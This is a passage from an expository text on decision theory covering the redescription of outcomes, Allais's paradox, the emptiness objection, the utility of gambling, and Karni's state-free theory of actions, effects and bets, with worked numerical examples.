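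We can also replace lotteries with something that is always possible. Ramsey used gambles of the form "a if N, b if not N", where N is a proposition the agent doesn't care about. Such a gamble can contradict itself if we read it as an act, just as a lottery can, but we can also read it as a conditional statement that might be true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker used statements like "a or b". "I gave it directly to Abbie or I gave it directly to Ben" is consistent, and a mother who has forgotten what she did could be pleased or sorry to learn that it is true. How pleased she is depends on how much she values each possibility and how likely she thinks it is, so the statement behaves much like a lottery.

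This approach removes the impossible lotteries and doesn't need a coin to choose the mother's action. But it measures her attitude to news about what she did, which is further removed from her choices than a preference between two gambles. It also replaces the known probabilities with her own degrees of belief, so we have to infer both her beliefs and her utilities from the same preferences. Those preferences do not determine a unique representation unless her utilities are unbounded.

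## When the way an outcome comes about matters

Fairness is a common reason for caring about how an outcome comes about. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used fairness to criticise independence. He imagined a society that can give a benefit to one of two people or toss a coin between them. Diamond thought the toss was better, even if it makes no difference which of them benefits, because it gives both a chance. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, adapted this example into that of the mother who would rather toss a coin than give her one treat directly to Abbie or Ben.

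### The mother's coin

Suppose the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", and the mother prefers that Ben gets it. Mixing each outcome half and half with "Ben gets the treat" turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second unchanged. Independence therefore requires her to prefer giving the treat to Ben over tossing the coin, but she prefers the toss. If she didn't mind which child got it, as in Diamond's example, independence would require her to be indifferent between all three options.

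Giving up independence is not enough to accommodate her. On this description, the toss is the same as giving the treat to Ben, except that half the time the outcome is worse. She therefore also violates stochastic dominance, the principle that replacing an outcome in a lottery with a better one makes the lottery better. Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion drops independence, but it still ranks the toss between its two outcomes. According to Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, the theory often forbids risk-averse agents to toss a coin between options they find equally good, which expected utility theory permits and which seems harmless.

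The usual repair is to describe the outcomes more fully. Suppose the mother's utilities are as follows:

| | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Given directly | 1 | 2 |
| After a fair toss | 4 | 5 |

The toss has an expected utility of 4.5, more than either direct gift, so the mother maximises expected utility.

The fuller description also explains why the mother doesn't toss again. Suppose Abbie wins the toss, and Ben points out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abbie the treat, so she should toss again. On the original description he is right, and the loser could make the same argument after every toss, so she would never hand over the treat. In Machina's example, the mother replies that Ben has had his chance. In the table, stopping now is worth 4, while tossing again is worth only 1.5 if a repeated toss is no fairer than a direct gift.

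Machina concluded instead that preferences may depend on risks the agent has already run. Both accounts can fit everything the mother does, but they differ over whether the first toss belongs in the description of the outcome or in the rule for evaluating the remaining options.

### Disappointment and the Allais choices

We can treat Allais's choices in the same way. Someone who picks gamble B and wins nothing had a 99% chance of winning at least a million and may be bitterly disappointed, whereas someone who picks D and wins nothing expected that result. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore counts winning nothing from B and winning nothing from D as different outcomes.

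An agent might assign utility 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning 1 million and 1.2 to winning 5 million, but −2 to winning nothing after choosing B. Then B has an expected utility of 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99, slightly less than the 1 for A, the sure million. C has an expected utility of 0.11 and D has 0.12. The agent therefore maximises expected utility by choosing A over B and D over C.

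The disappointment has to be severe because it occurs only once in a hundred times. If the utility of 5 million is u(5), the agent prefers A to B only if disappointment lowers utility by more than 10u(5) − 11. With u(5) = 1.2, this threshold is 1, which is the whole difference in utility between nothing and a million. With u(5) = 1.5, it is 4. Some level of disappointment always reconciles the choices with expected utility, but it may be more than anybody feels.

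Feelings can't be the full explanation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person near death whose children will receive the money without learning about the gamble. Nobody will be disappointed, but the person might still choose as Allais expected. The relevant outcome is then something like "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk", which describes what the person did rather than how anyone feels.

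Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that such repairs are usually incomplete. If disappointment matters after B, it should matter after C and D too, and we need a theory of how much.

In one simple version, the agent loses k times the shortfall whenever a result falls below the lottery's average utility. With the utilities above and k = 0.8, A is worth 1, B about 0.995, C about 0.032 and D about 0.034, so the agent again chooses A over B and D over C. This happens for any k between about 0.53 and 0.99. Because the same k applies to every lottery, we can estimate it from some choices and test it on others.

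But this agent violates independence for lotteries over money, just as Allais said a reasonable person might. To keep the axiom, we would have to make the disappointment part of the outcome. We would then need lotteries that give "nothing, after nearly winning a million" any probability we like, which is impossible because changing the probabilities changes how disappointed the agent will be. Baccelli and Mongin reach a similar conclusion from existing theories of regret and disappointment, which can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

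### Outcomes that include the act of choice

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) distinguishes "culmination outcomes", which include only the final result, from "comprehensive outcomes", which also include the process of choosing. Sen gives the example of a garden-party guest who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but would not take it on their own initiative. The culmination outcome, sitting in that chair, is the same either way. Action–outcome pairs are enough to represent this guest's preferences, because taking the chair and accepting it from the host are different actions.

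Pairing outcomes with actions is not always enough to explain a choice. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an earlier example of Sen's, from 1993, in which someone picks a slice of cake before another person does. From three slices of different sizes, this person takes the middle one. When only the two smaller slices are on offer, they take the smallest. No ranking of the slices can explain this, because the middle and smallest slices were available both times. Pairing each slice with the action of taking it doesn't help, because those actions were also available both times. The person wants to avoid taking the largest slice on offer, so we have to include the alternatives in the description of the action.

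Another of Sen's examples is similar but needs a different treatment. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This person may attach no importance to the act of choosing. They have learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, so they now expect tea there to be less pleasant. We can keep the utility of every possible evening fixed and change only the probabilities.

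If we describe the cake slices as "largest", "second largest" and so on, taking a given slice from a plate of three is a different option from taking it from a plate of two, so choices from the two plates can no longer conflict. Baccelli and Mongin observe that the principle Sen's example seemed to refute then holds, but only because it no longer applies to anything in the example.

### The emptiness objection

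Including actions in outcomes can make expected utility compatible with any ranking of actions. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite set of actions, and each action a leads to a fixed lottery over outcomes, in which outcome o has probability pₐ(o). The pair (a, o) can then occur only if the agent chooses a. Take any complete and transitive ranking of the actions, and let r(a) be the rank of a, with higher numbers for better actions. Now define

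U(a, o) = r(a) for every outcome o.

Since the probabilities in each lottery sum to 1, the expected utility of a is

Σpₐ(o)U(a, o) = r(a)Σpₐ(o) = r(a).

The agent maximises expected utility, however strange its ranking is. If someone would rather burn a £10 note than keep it, we assign a higher utility to everything that follows from burning it.

The ranking also tells us nothing about how much the agent cares about outcomes. Let w be any function that assigns a number to each outcome, and define

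U(a, o) = r(a) + w(o) − Σpₐ(o′)w(o′),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o′. The last two terms cancel when we take the average, so the expected utility of a is still r(a). We could let w assign 10 to a glad friend and 0 to a hurt one, or the reverse, and the critic from the previous section would come out as kind or malicious on the basis of exactly the same choices.

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah published a version of this argument for utility functions over whole histories of observations and actions. For any policy, meaning a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible history, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to an action if the policy would select it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always gets the highest possible utility, even if it is a robot that only twitches. Shah concluded that maximising some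 expected utility doesn't show that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

The theorem for pairs still has content, because preferences over lotteries that mix pairs from different actions can easily violate independence. The objection applies when we observe only one lottery for each action, as is often the case with actual choices.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that expected utility theory alone rules out no behaviour, but replies that many respectable scientific theories also make predictions only when combined with other assumptions. We can usually assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are. If one of them gives away a queen for nothing, that is evidence against the combination of expected utility theory and these assumptions. This is a good reply, but the assumptions about what people want have to come from somewhere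 other than the choices we are trying to explain.

The arguments for the axioms also weaken. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an online essay, points out that someone might enjoy travelling in a circle between three cities and willingly pay for each leg. A money pump does not harm this traveller, who gets what they paid for. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that some people may value certain kinds of gamble for their own sake. If so, their losses in staged versions of Allais's problem don't show that these people are irrational.

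### Limiting the distinctions

John Broome's remedy in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a similar rule, which treats outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

Suppose someone can take a covered cup with their left hand from a tray where 60% of the cups contain tea, or with their right hand from a tray where 50% do. The rest contain milk. The person prefers tea to milk, but uses their right hand. Without any restriction, we could explain this by assigning a high utility to tea taken with the right hand. If there is no reason to care which hand one uses, Broome's rule requires the same utility for tea taken with either hand, and the choice is a mistake.

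The rule has no such effect on the mother or the critic, because it is reasonable to care about fairness and honesty. How much the rule excludes therefore depends on which preferences we judge reasonable, and the axioms don't determine that. The rule also protects independence from any reasonable counterexample. If disappointment is a good reason for choosing A and D, the outcomes differ and the choices don't violate the axiom; otherwise, the choices are unreasonable. The disagreement is therefore about whether disappointment is a good reason.

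Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects any restriction of this kind. He considers someone who has an irrational preference between two outcomes that Broome's rule treats as one, and who would pay to get the outcome they prefer. Broome's rule implies that this person violates expected utility, even though they are acting exactly in line with their desires. Schwarz would instead criticise the desire.

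That seems right if the purpose of the theory is to connect desires with choices. Schwarz notes that economists instead want to derive regularities such as the law of demand, which they can do only if utility depends on a limited set of things, such as the goods people own. Schwarz therefore thinks the dispute about redescription is largely verbal. Not everyone agrees. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Mongin and Baccelli criticise the philosopher Richard Bradley for largely endorsing redescription.

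We can also make the theory testable again without judging what is reasonable, by requiring each pair to keep its utility from one choice to the next. Then, if the same action leads to different lotteries on different occasions, we can no longer choose utilities to fit every pattern of choice. In the mother's case, "Abbie gets it after a toss" and "Ben gets it after a toss" would have fixed utilities, whatever the bias of the coin. Suppose one coin gives Ben a 99% chance, another gives him a 1% chance, and a third is fair. The expected utility of the fair toss is halfway between those of the other two, so the fair toss can't be better than both. But a mother who wants to be fair will probably prefer it to both. If she does, her choices refute the hypothesis that she cares only about who gets the treat and whether a coin decided it.

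We could respond by treating every bias as a separate action, with its own pairs. Then each pair occurs in only one lottery again, and the utilities fit anything. A better response is to state how the value of a toss depends on its bias. Suppose the direct gifts are still worth 1 and 2, and a toss that gives Ben the treat with probability x is worth

1 + x + 12x(1 − x).

The fair toss is worth 4.5, as before. But under this formula, the best coin gives Ben the treat about 54% of the time, because the mother slightly prefers him to have it. We could ask her whether she would like such a coin. If not, we have to change the formula.

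*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that agents who are consistent across a very wide range of choices maximise expected utility. These agents select from lists of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, and their selection depends only on the list. Sometimes they have to appoint a successor to choose for them, knowing only the probabilities of the lists the successor might face. They are consistent if they always want the successor to choose as they would.

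We can see why by applying it to Allais's choices. Suppose that with probability 0.11 the successor will choose between 1 million and the gamble s, which gives 5 million with probability 10/11. Otherwise, the successor has no choice and the outcome is fixed. If the fixed outcome is nothing, the agent is choosing between C and D, and wants a successor who will take s. If it is 1 million, the agent is choosing between A and B, and wants a successor who will take the million. The agent can't do both when choosing for themselves, so in one of the two cases they appoint someone who would choose differently than they would.

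This gives expected utility real content but excludes the agents that concern us here. The mother cares about what she does, as well as who might get the treat and with what probability. If we include her actions in the outcomes, she fits the theorem only if any action could lead to any of these outcomes. But giving the treat to Ben directly cannot lead to the outcome "Ben gets it after a fair toss".

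### Liking or disliking risk itself

Some people care about taking a risk, whatever the prizes are. Casino visitors may enjoy it, and anxious people may dislike it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected a "specific utility of gambling" as contradictory. They admitted in a footnote that this might sound paradoxical, but they expected anyone who had seriously tried to write down axioms for such a utility to agree.

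Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, found a precise form of the difficulty. They begin with a general formula, on which a sure outcome x is at least as good as a gamble P exactly when

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P).

Here W is expected utility and C is the cost of gambling, which is negative for people who enjoy it. If C can be any function of x and P, the emptiness objection applies again, because the formula fits any preferences between sure outcomes and gambles, even intransitive ones. We can choose C so that the left side exceeds the right by 1 when the agent prefers x, falls short by 1 when the agent prefers P, and equals it when the agent is indifferent.

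Letting the cost depend only on the sure outcome gives a theory with testable consequences. The agent then has two utility functions, u and v, and values a gamble at the expected value of u and a sure outcome x at v(x). Independence still holds among gambles and can fail only when one of the options is certain.

They prove that an agent of this kind satisfies stochastic dominance only if it maximises ordinary expected utility. Suppose v(x) is greater than u(x), and some outcome y is better than x. The value of a gamble that gives y with probability ε and x otherwise approaches u(x) as ε shrinks, so for small enough ε it is below v(x). The agent then prefers x for certain to a gamble that gives x or something better. If v(x) is less than u(x) and some outcome is worse than x, then by the same reasoning the agent prefers a gamble with a small chance of the worse outcome, and x otherwise, to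 x for certain. So u and v must be equal, except perhaps for the best and worst outcomes, where we can make them equal without changing any preference.

The model explains Allais's choices. In one of Diecidue and colleagues' examples, a person has $10,000 in the bank. For certain gains, v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), where ln is the natural logarithm. For gambles, u(x) = 0.95v(x). The table shows the values of Allais's options and of one more, E.

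| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| A: 1 million for certain | 4.62 |
| B: 5 million (0.10), 1 million (0.89), nothing (0.01) | 4.49 |
| C: 1 million (0.11), nothing (0.89) | 0.48 |
| D: 5 million (0.10), nothing (0.90) | 0.59 |
| E: 5 million (0.01), 1 million (0.99) | 4.40 |

This person chooses A over B and D over C. But they also choose A over E, although E gives at least a million and might give five million. They would refuse a free chance of turning the million into five million unless the chance were above about 15%.

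People who enjoy gambling make the opposite mistake. Some roulette players bet the same amount on odd and on even. They get their money back unless the ball lands on zero, in which case they lose both bets, so they can't win anything. Suppose v(x) = x, and gambling adds one unit to every result, so u(x) = x + 1. Two bets of 5 units are then worth 1 − 10/37, or about 0.73, while not playing is worth 0.

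Few people would turn down E if they noticed that it can't turn out worse than A. Diecidue and colleagues suggest that people may follow dominance when it is obvious and the gambling model otherwise. In our example, this leads to a cycle. The person prefers A to B and B to E because of the values in the table, but prefers E to A because of dominance. In 2002, Han Bleichrodt and Ulrich Schmidt developed a theory of this kind, which keeps dominance but gives up transitivity.

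Sometimes the penalty for risk is rational. A person might have to sign a contract before playing a gamble, or be unable to make plans until it is over. We can include these disadvantages in the outcomes. A million that arrives after months of uncertainty is worth less than a million now, so E no longer offers the same million as A, and refusing E doesn't violate dominance.

If the person dislikes the risk itself, we could likewise try distinguishing "1 million for certain" from "1 million from a gamble". The choices in the table then no longer conflict with dominance and independence. But "1 million for certain", like the mother's direct gifts, can't be a prize in a lottery, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can't measure its utility.

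## Karni's theory of actions, effects and bets

The mother knows that her coin is fair, but someone deciding whether to take up exercise has only an opinion about how much it lowers the risk of illness. To represent this person's preferences over actions and their effects, we have to recover their probabilities as well as their utilities.

### Savage's framework

Savage published the standard theory of this kind in 1954. A state settles everything the agent is uncertain about, a consequence is what the agent ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, carrying an umbrella keeps you dry in the state where it rains and is a nuisance in the state where it doesn't. If the agent's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, they value an act f at

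Σπ(s)u(f(s)),

where π(s) is the agent's own probability for state s. (Savage needs infinitely many states, so his formula has an integral instead of a sum.)

Savage infers probabilities from bets. If you would rather win £100 on rain than on snow, you presumably think rain is more likely. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the axioms behind this inference. One requires that the event you prefer to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Another concerns constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. It requires that if you prefer £100 for certain to £50 for certain, you also prefer winning £100 to winning £50 if it rains, unless you are sure that it won't.

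*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) describes a person who violates the axiom about prizes. While alive, this person values every dollar equally, but money left at death is worth its square root. They can bet on an event with probability 1/20 in which they live, or on one with probability 1/3 in which they die. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth 100/20 = 5 and the second 10/3, or about 3.3. If the prize is $25, the first is worth 1.25 and the second about 1.7, so the person switches to the second bet. In this example, we can tell from the person's choices that the value of money depends on the state.

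### One ranking, many probabilities

Choices often do not reveal a person's probabilities. Suppose someone's preferences fit probabilities of 0.5 for illness and 0.5 for health, with the same utility function for money in both states. Multiplying the probabilities by weights of 1 and 3, then rescaling them to sum to 1, gives 0.25 and 0.75. These fit the same preferences if the utilities are divided by those weights.

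| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original utility of £r | u(r) | u(r) |
| New probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New utility of £r | u(r) | u(r)/3 |

A bet that pays £r in illness and £t in health was worth 0.5u(r) + 0.5u(t). It is now worth 0.25u(r) + 0.25u(t), half as much. The value of every bet halves, so their order does not change. The person may think that illness and health are equally likely, or that illness is less likely but money matters three times as much when one is ill.

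Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, points out that any positive weights with an upper limit would work. Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumes that a constant act has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this, and no choice between acts can test it. The difficulty remains even if every constant act is possible.

*Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni 2007) shows that new evidence does not help distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose 80% of people who will fall ill test positive, and 40% of the others do. After a positive result, the original probabilities become 2/3 for illness and 1/3 for health, and the new ones 0.4 and 0.6. The bet is now worth (2/3)u(r) + (1/3)u(t) on the first description and 0.4u(r) + 0.2u(t) on the second. Money in illness has twice the weight of money in health on both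 descriptions, so they still rank all bets the same way.

One remedy is to return to von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second ranking, over lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an amount of money. We could ask the person to imagine a 25% chance of illness and a 75% chance of health, and ask whether they would rather receive an extra £100 if ill or if healthy. If they don't mind which, the extra money matters three times as much to them in illness, and we can then work out from their actual bets how likely they think illness is. But they have to rank lotteries with chances of illness that they may not believe, and they never face such lotteries in real choices.

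### Agents who influence the states

In Savage's theory, the probability of a state does not depend on which act the agent chooses. Since 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze had been studying agents who can influence which state occurs. In Baccelli's example, a manager decides whether an employee gets a promotion. She prefers $50 to $0. But if a bet pays $100 when the employee is not promoted, she doesn't care whether it pays $50 or $0 when the employee is promoted, because she will refuse the promotion and collect the $100. These preferences violate Savage's axiom about constant acts.

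Drèze used a framework in which each state leads to a lottery. Its creators, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, assumed that it doesn't matter whether the lottery takes place before or after the agent learns the state. But suppose a coin toss determines whether the manager wins $100 for promoting the employee or for not doing so. If she sees the coin first, she can make sure of the money. If she has to decide first, she has only an even chance. Drèze therefore allowed agents to prefer an early draw. They then value an act f at the highest value of

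Σπ(s)u(f(s), s)

that they can achieve by choosing π from a set of probability distributions.

Drèze's theory does not require us to observe how the agent influences the states, but it leaves out the disutility of influencing them. Drèze and Rustichini claimed in a 2004 survey that the theory determines the probabilities uniquely if the agent can influence every state, but Baccelli gives a counterexample. Suppose an agent can change the probabilities of three states, but the first and third always have the same probability p. We can replace these two probabilities with p/2 and 3p/2, multiply the utilities in the first state by 2 and those in the third by 2/3, and leave the second state unchanged, and every bet will keep the same value. Uniqueness therefore requires the agent to have enough independent ways of changing the probabilities, as well as some influence over each one.

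### Actions, effects and bets

The economist Edi Karni removed states from the theory in *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (2005, published in a journal in 2006). The agent chooses an action a and a bet b together. The action influences which effect θ occurs, and the bet then pays an amount of money b(θ). In one of Karni's examples, a person takes up diet and exercise (the action) to reduce the risk of a heart attack and also buys health and life insurance (the bet). The effect is the person's state of health.

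In this first version, the agent values (a, b) at

fₐ(Σπ(θ; a)u(b(θ), θ)),

where π(θ; a) is the probability of θ under a and fₐ is an increasing function that can differ between actions. Karni acknowledged in 2007 that the probabilities still depend on a convention. If we reweight them and divide the utilities by the weights, we can undo the effect on each action's value by changing fₐ.

The 2008 paper, finalized in 2011, removes this freedom by letting the agent receive information before choosing. An observation x might be a blood test result, and o means no new information. A plan, denoted I, specifies an action and a bet for each observation, including o, and the agent ranks these plans.

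### The axioms

I[x: a, b] denotes the plan that prescribes action a and bet b after x and otherwise agrees with I. The first two axioms are familiar.

*Weak order: the ranking ≽ of plans is complete and transitive.*

*Continuity: for every plan I, the set of plans I′ with I′ ≽ I and the set with I ≽ I′ are both closed.*

Continuity means that if a sequence of plans, each at least as good as plan I, converges to some plan, then that plan is also at least as good as I. The same holds for plans no better than I. This axiom concerns small changes in actions and payments, rather than the small changes in probability that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom concerned.

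*Coordinate independence: I[x: a, b] ≽ I′[x: a, b] if and only if I[x: a′, b′] ≽ I′[x: a′, b′].*

If two plans agree on what to do after x, what they prescribe after x doesn't affect which plan the agent prefers. This axiom is a weaker form of Savage's sure-thing principle, and Allais's objection applies to it too. If there are at least three possible observations, including o, and each matters to the agent, the three axioms let us value a plan by assigning a value to what it prescribes after each observation and adding these values up.

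The next axiom concerns money. The notation b[θ: r] means the bet b with its payment on effect θ changed to r, and c and c′ are two more bets. The agent must care about payments on θ under both of the actions and observations involved.

*Independent betting preferences: suppose that, given a and x, b[θ: r] ≽ b′[θ: r′] and b′[θ: r″] ≽ b[θ: r‴]. Suppose also that, given a′ and x′, c[θ: r′] ≽ c′[θ: r]. Then, given a′ and x′, c[θ: r″] ≽ c′[θ: r‴].*

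The first two comparisons use the other payments in b and b′ as a yardstick to show that, if θ occurs, going from r‴ to r″ is worth at least as much as going from r to r′. The axiom requires this to remain true under any other action and observation. For example, suppose someone who doesn't exercise would, when ill, value going from £10,000 to £30,000 exactly as much as going from nothing to £10,000. If they exercise, they must also value the two increases equally when ill.

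*Belief consistency: I[o: a, b] ~ I[o: a, b′] if and only if I[X: a, b] ~ I[X: a, b′], where I[X: a, b] prescribes a and b after every observation except o.*

An agent who is indifferent between two bets without information must also be indifferent between them if information will arrive but they can't use it. As a result, the probability of an effect without information is the average of its probabilities after the possible observations, weighted by how likely each observation is.

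### Constant-utility bets

We still have to separate the probability of an effect from the value of money when that effect occurs. Karni does this with constant-utility bets, whose payments exactly offset how good or bad the effects themselves are. Savage assumed that bets with equal payments are constant-utility bets, whereas Karni identifies constant-utility bets from the agent's preferences.

An action matters to the agent because it is pleasant or burdensome in itself and because it influences the effects. Only the influence depends on what the agent has observed. An agent may learn from a blood test that exercise would do him a lot of good, but exercise will be just as tiring. If he holds a bet that makes all effects equally good, the influence no longer matters, so the test should not change how strongly he prefers one action to another. Karni defines a constant-utility bet b̄ by this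 property, measuring the strength of the preference by what the agent would give up elsewhere in the plan. He also requires that no other bet is as good as b̄ under every action and after every observation.

Two further axioms apply only to constant-utility bets. The trade-offs between actions and the rest of the plan must be the same for every such bet, and the agent's ranking of pairs (a, b̄) must be the same after every observation. Karni also assumes that, for each action and observation, every bet is exactly as good as some constant-utility bet.

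On this assumption, the ranking satisfies all seven axioms if and only if the agent values a plan I, which prescribes action aₓ and bet bₓ after x, at

Σμ(x)[Σπ(θ | x, aₓ)u(bₓ(θ), θ) + v(aₓ)].

The outer sum runs over the observations and the inner one over the effects. The probability μ(x) of an observation doesn't depend on the action, because the observation comes first. The last term, v(aₓ), is the action's own contribution to utility and is negative if the action is unpleasant. In the earlier notation for action–outcome pairs, the utility of a pair is u(o) + c(a), where the outcome o consists of an effect and an amount of money.

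Each action has a unique joint probability distribution over observations and effects if the actions influence the effects in enough different ways. More exactly, whenever we attach unequal positive weights to the effects, the expected weight after some observation must differ between two actions. Baccelli's three states do not meet this condition, because weights of 1/2, 1 and 3/2 give an expected weight of 1 whatever the value of p. The utility functions and v share a single unit, which we can choose freely.

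### Exercise and insurance

Suppose the only effects are illness and health, and payments are in thousands of pounds. A payment of r gives a certain person utility r in health and 2r − 30 in illness, so illness is bad in itself and makes extra money twice as valuable. Exercise lowers the person's utility by 2, so v(exercise) = −2 and v(no exercise) = 0. The person thinks the probability of illness is 0.1 with exercise and 0.2 without it.

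An insurance policy that costs 2 and pays 16 in illness is a constant-utility bet. In health, the insured person has −2, with utility −2. In illness, they have 14, with utility 28 − 30 = −2.

| | No exercise | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | −6 | −5 |
| Insurance | −2 | −4 |

The person exercises without insurance but stops once insured, because the insurance covers any loss that exercise might have prevented. Economists call this moral hazard. At a premium of 2, the insurer would profit if customers exercised, since it would pay out 1.6 on average. But customers who don't exercise cost it 3.2 on average, so it loses money.

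Suppose the person can also take a blood test that is equally likely to show high or low cholesterol. After a high result, they put the probability of illness at 0.35 without exercise and 0.15 with it. After a low result, they put it at 0.05 either way. These probabilities average to 0.2 without exercise and 0.1 with it, as belief consistency requires. An uninsured person exercises only after a high result, and this plan is worth −4, compared with −5 without the test, so they would pay up to about £900 for the test. If the insurance policy is the only bet on offer, they never exercise, so the test is worth nothing to them.

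### Recovering the probabilities

If we know only the person's preferences, we first look for constant-utility bets. The insurance policy qualifies because the person's preference for not exercising is equally strong after either result. A bet that pays 0 in health and 15 in illness also qualifies. This bet pays 2 more than the insurance policy in health and 1 more in illness. These two increases must add the same amount of utility, so a unit of money adds twice as much utility in illness as in health.

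Next, we ask the person, assuming that they don't exercise, how much they would give up in health to receive an extra £1,000 in illness. They would give up at most £500. The probability of illness times 2 must therefore be half the probability of health, which makes illness four times less likely than health and gives it a probability of 0.2. If we had followed Savage and assumed that money is equally valuable in both cases, we would have got 1/3. (The theorem requires actions that vary continuously, such as minutes of exercise per week, but the calculation is the same for any two of them.)

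Savage's assumption would also give a probability of 2/11 with exercise. These mistaken probabilities can still match all the person's choices before the test if we multiply expected utility by 1.2 without exercise and by 1.1 with it, but they fail after the test. Suppose a bet pays 40 in health and 35 in illness, which gives a utility of 40 in both cases. After a high result, the person prefers not to exercise, by 40 to 38. If we update the mistaken probabilities and keep the multipliers, exercise appears better, by about 36.3 to 35.6. One such choice is enough to reject these probabilities. They also imply that a high result was more likely if the person later chooses not to exercise, although the test comes before that choice.

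Karni's 2007 paper shows how this kind of mistake could matter. A boat owner pays a skipper according to where the boat finishes, to encourage hard training that the owner can't monitor. The owner predicts the skipper's choices correctly but doesn't know that the skipper cares about winning for its own sake, and so misjudges the skipper's probabilities. This error does no harm at first. Then another boat withdraws, both update their beliefs, and they agree on a new contract. The owner expects it to make the skipper train hard, but it may not.

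### Where the assumptions fail

The theory requires the agent to care about money whatever the effect. Someone with no heirs may not mind what happens to their money after death. They would then bet exactly like a person who is certain to survive, so the theory can't measure how likely they think death is. Even if money always matters, it may not compensate for the effect. If no payment could make a severe illness as good as health, there are no constant-utility bets.

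A bet can also change the action it is meant to measure. If the critic will win £100 when the friend is glad, a lie told out of kindness becomes one told for money. The utility of lying then depends on the bet, but v(a) has to be the same for every bet.

The formula also doesn't fit people who mind illness more when they could have prevented it. For them, the disutility of not exercising depends on whether they fall ill, but v(a) is the same for every effect. With a wide range of actions and test results, there will generally be no constant-utility bet for such a person, because a payment large enough to make up for regret after one action would be too large after another.

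The assumption about money is the easiest to violate. Suppose a person has £9,000, and the utility of money in illness is the square root of their total wealth. Going from £9,000 to £16,000 is worth as much to them as going from £16,000 to £25,000. If they choose a treatment that costs £5,000, the same two increases start from £4,000 and £11,000, and are worth about 1.32 and 1.16 times as much as before. They are no longer equally valuable, which violates independent betting preferences. We could treat a fixed fee as part of the bet, but that doesn't work if the action changes what the person needs money for. *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni, 2013) drops the restriction and allows an agent's attitude to risk, given an effect, to depend on the action. Karni considers this essential when actions have monetary consequences that interact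 with wealth.

Baccelli has two broader objections. First, Karni's method requires us to observe which action the agent chooses, but moral hazard is a problem for insurers mainly because they can't observe this. Second, even when the method works, it recovers only the agent's beliefs about illness given each action. An observer who wants to use the agent's beliefs in their own decision may need the agent's unconditional beliefs about illness, which the method doesn't recover.

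The second objection matters less if we only want to explain the agent's choice of action, which depends on the probabilities given each action. But the axioms do not determine what those probabilities mean. Karni interprets them as the agent's beliefs about their own influence. Someone might instead exercise because they think naturally healthy people are more inclined to do so, which would make exercising a sign of good health. Their choices could satisfy every axiom, and we would infer a lower probability of illness given exercise even if they thought that exercise does not prevent illness.

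## Ranking prospects on the supposition of an act

One person may exercise to prevent illness and another because exercising is a sign of good health, but both consider illness less likely on the supposition that they exercise. In several theories, the agent ranks prospects that include such a supposition. These prospects have the form "X, supposing that I do A", which we write as X ‖ A, and the agent compares them under different suppositions as well as under the same one. For the person in the office kitchen, tea, supposing that they wait, may be better than tea, supposing that they take the last bag.

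### Conditional preferences

A preference about X on the supposition of A is different from a preference about the conjunction "X and A", though the two are easy to confuse. Armendt compares having medical insurance, supposing that I am seriously ill in hospital, with being seriously ill in hospital, supposing that I have insurance. I would welcome the first but not the second, although the conjunction is the same in both cases.

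A conditional preference also differs from a preference for the statement "if A, then X". Armendt borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which a die pays $2 for a six, $1 for a five and nothing otherwise. On the supposition that the die lands on three or more, "two or six" is better than "one, five or six". The first can then only mean a six, which pays $2, while the second means a five or a six, which pays $1.50 on average.

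The order is reversed for the statements "if it lands on three or more, it lands on two or six" and "if it lands on three or more, it lands on one, five or six" when each counts as true whenever its if-clause is false. The first is then true for one, two and six, with an average payment of about 67 cents, and the second is true for one, two, five and six, with an average of 75 cents.

Supposing A also differs from learning A. The agent ranks X ‖ A now, without coming to believe A, and can even rank X on the supposition that X is false.

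### Averaging over the parts of a condition

In *Conditional expected utility*, Luce and Krantz (1971) let agents rank decisions that are conditional on events. In their example, a traveller chooses between means of transport. In Savage's theory, a state must specify both the plane's delay and the traffic on the roads, although someone who flies never finds out how long the drive would have taken. With conditional decisions, the traveller can evaluate the flight using only the uncertainties that affect flights.

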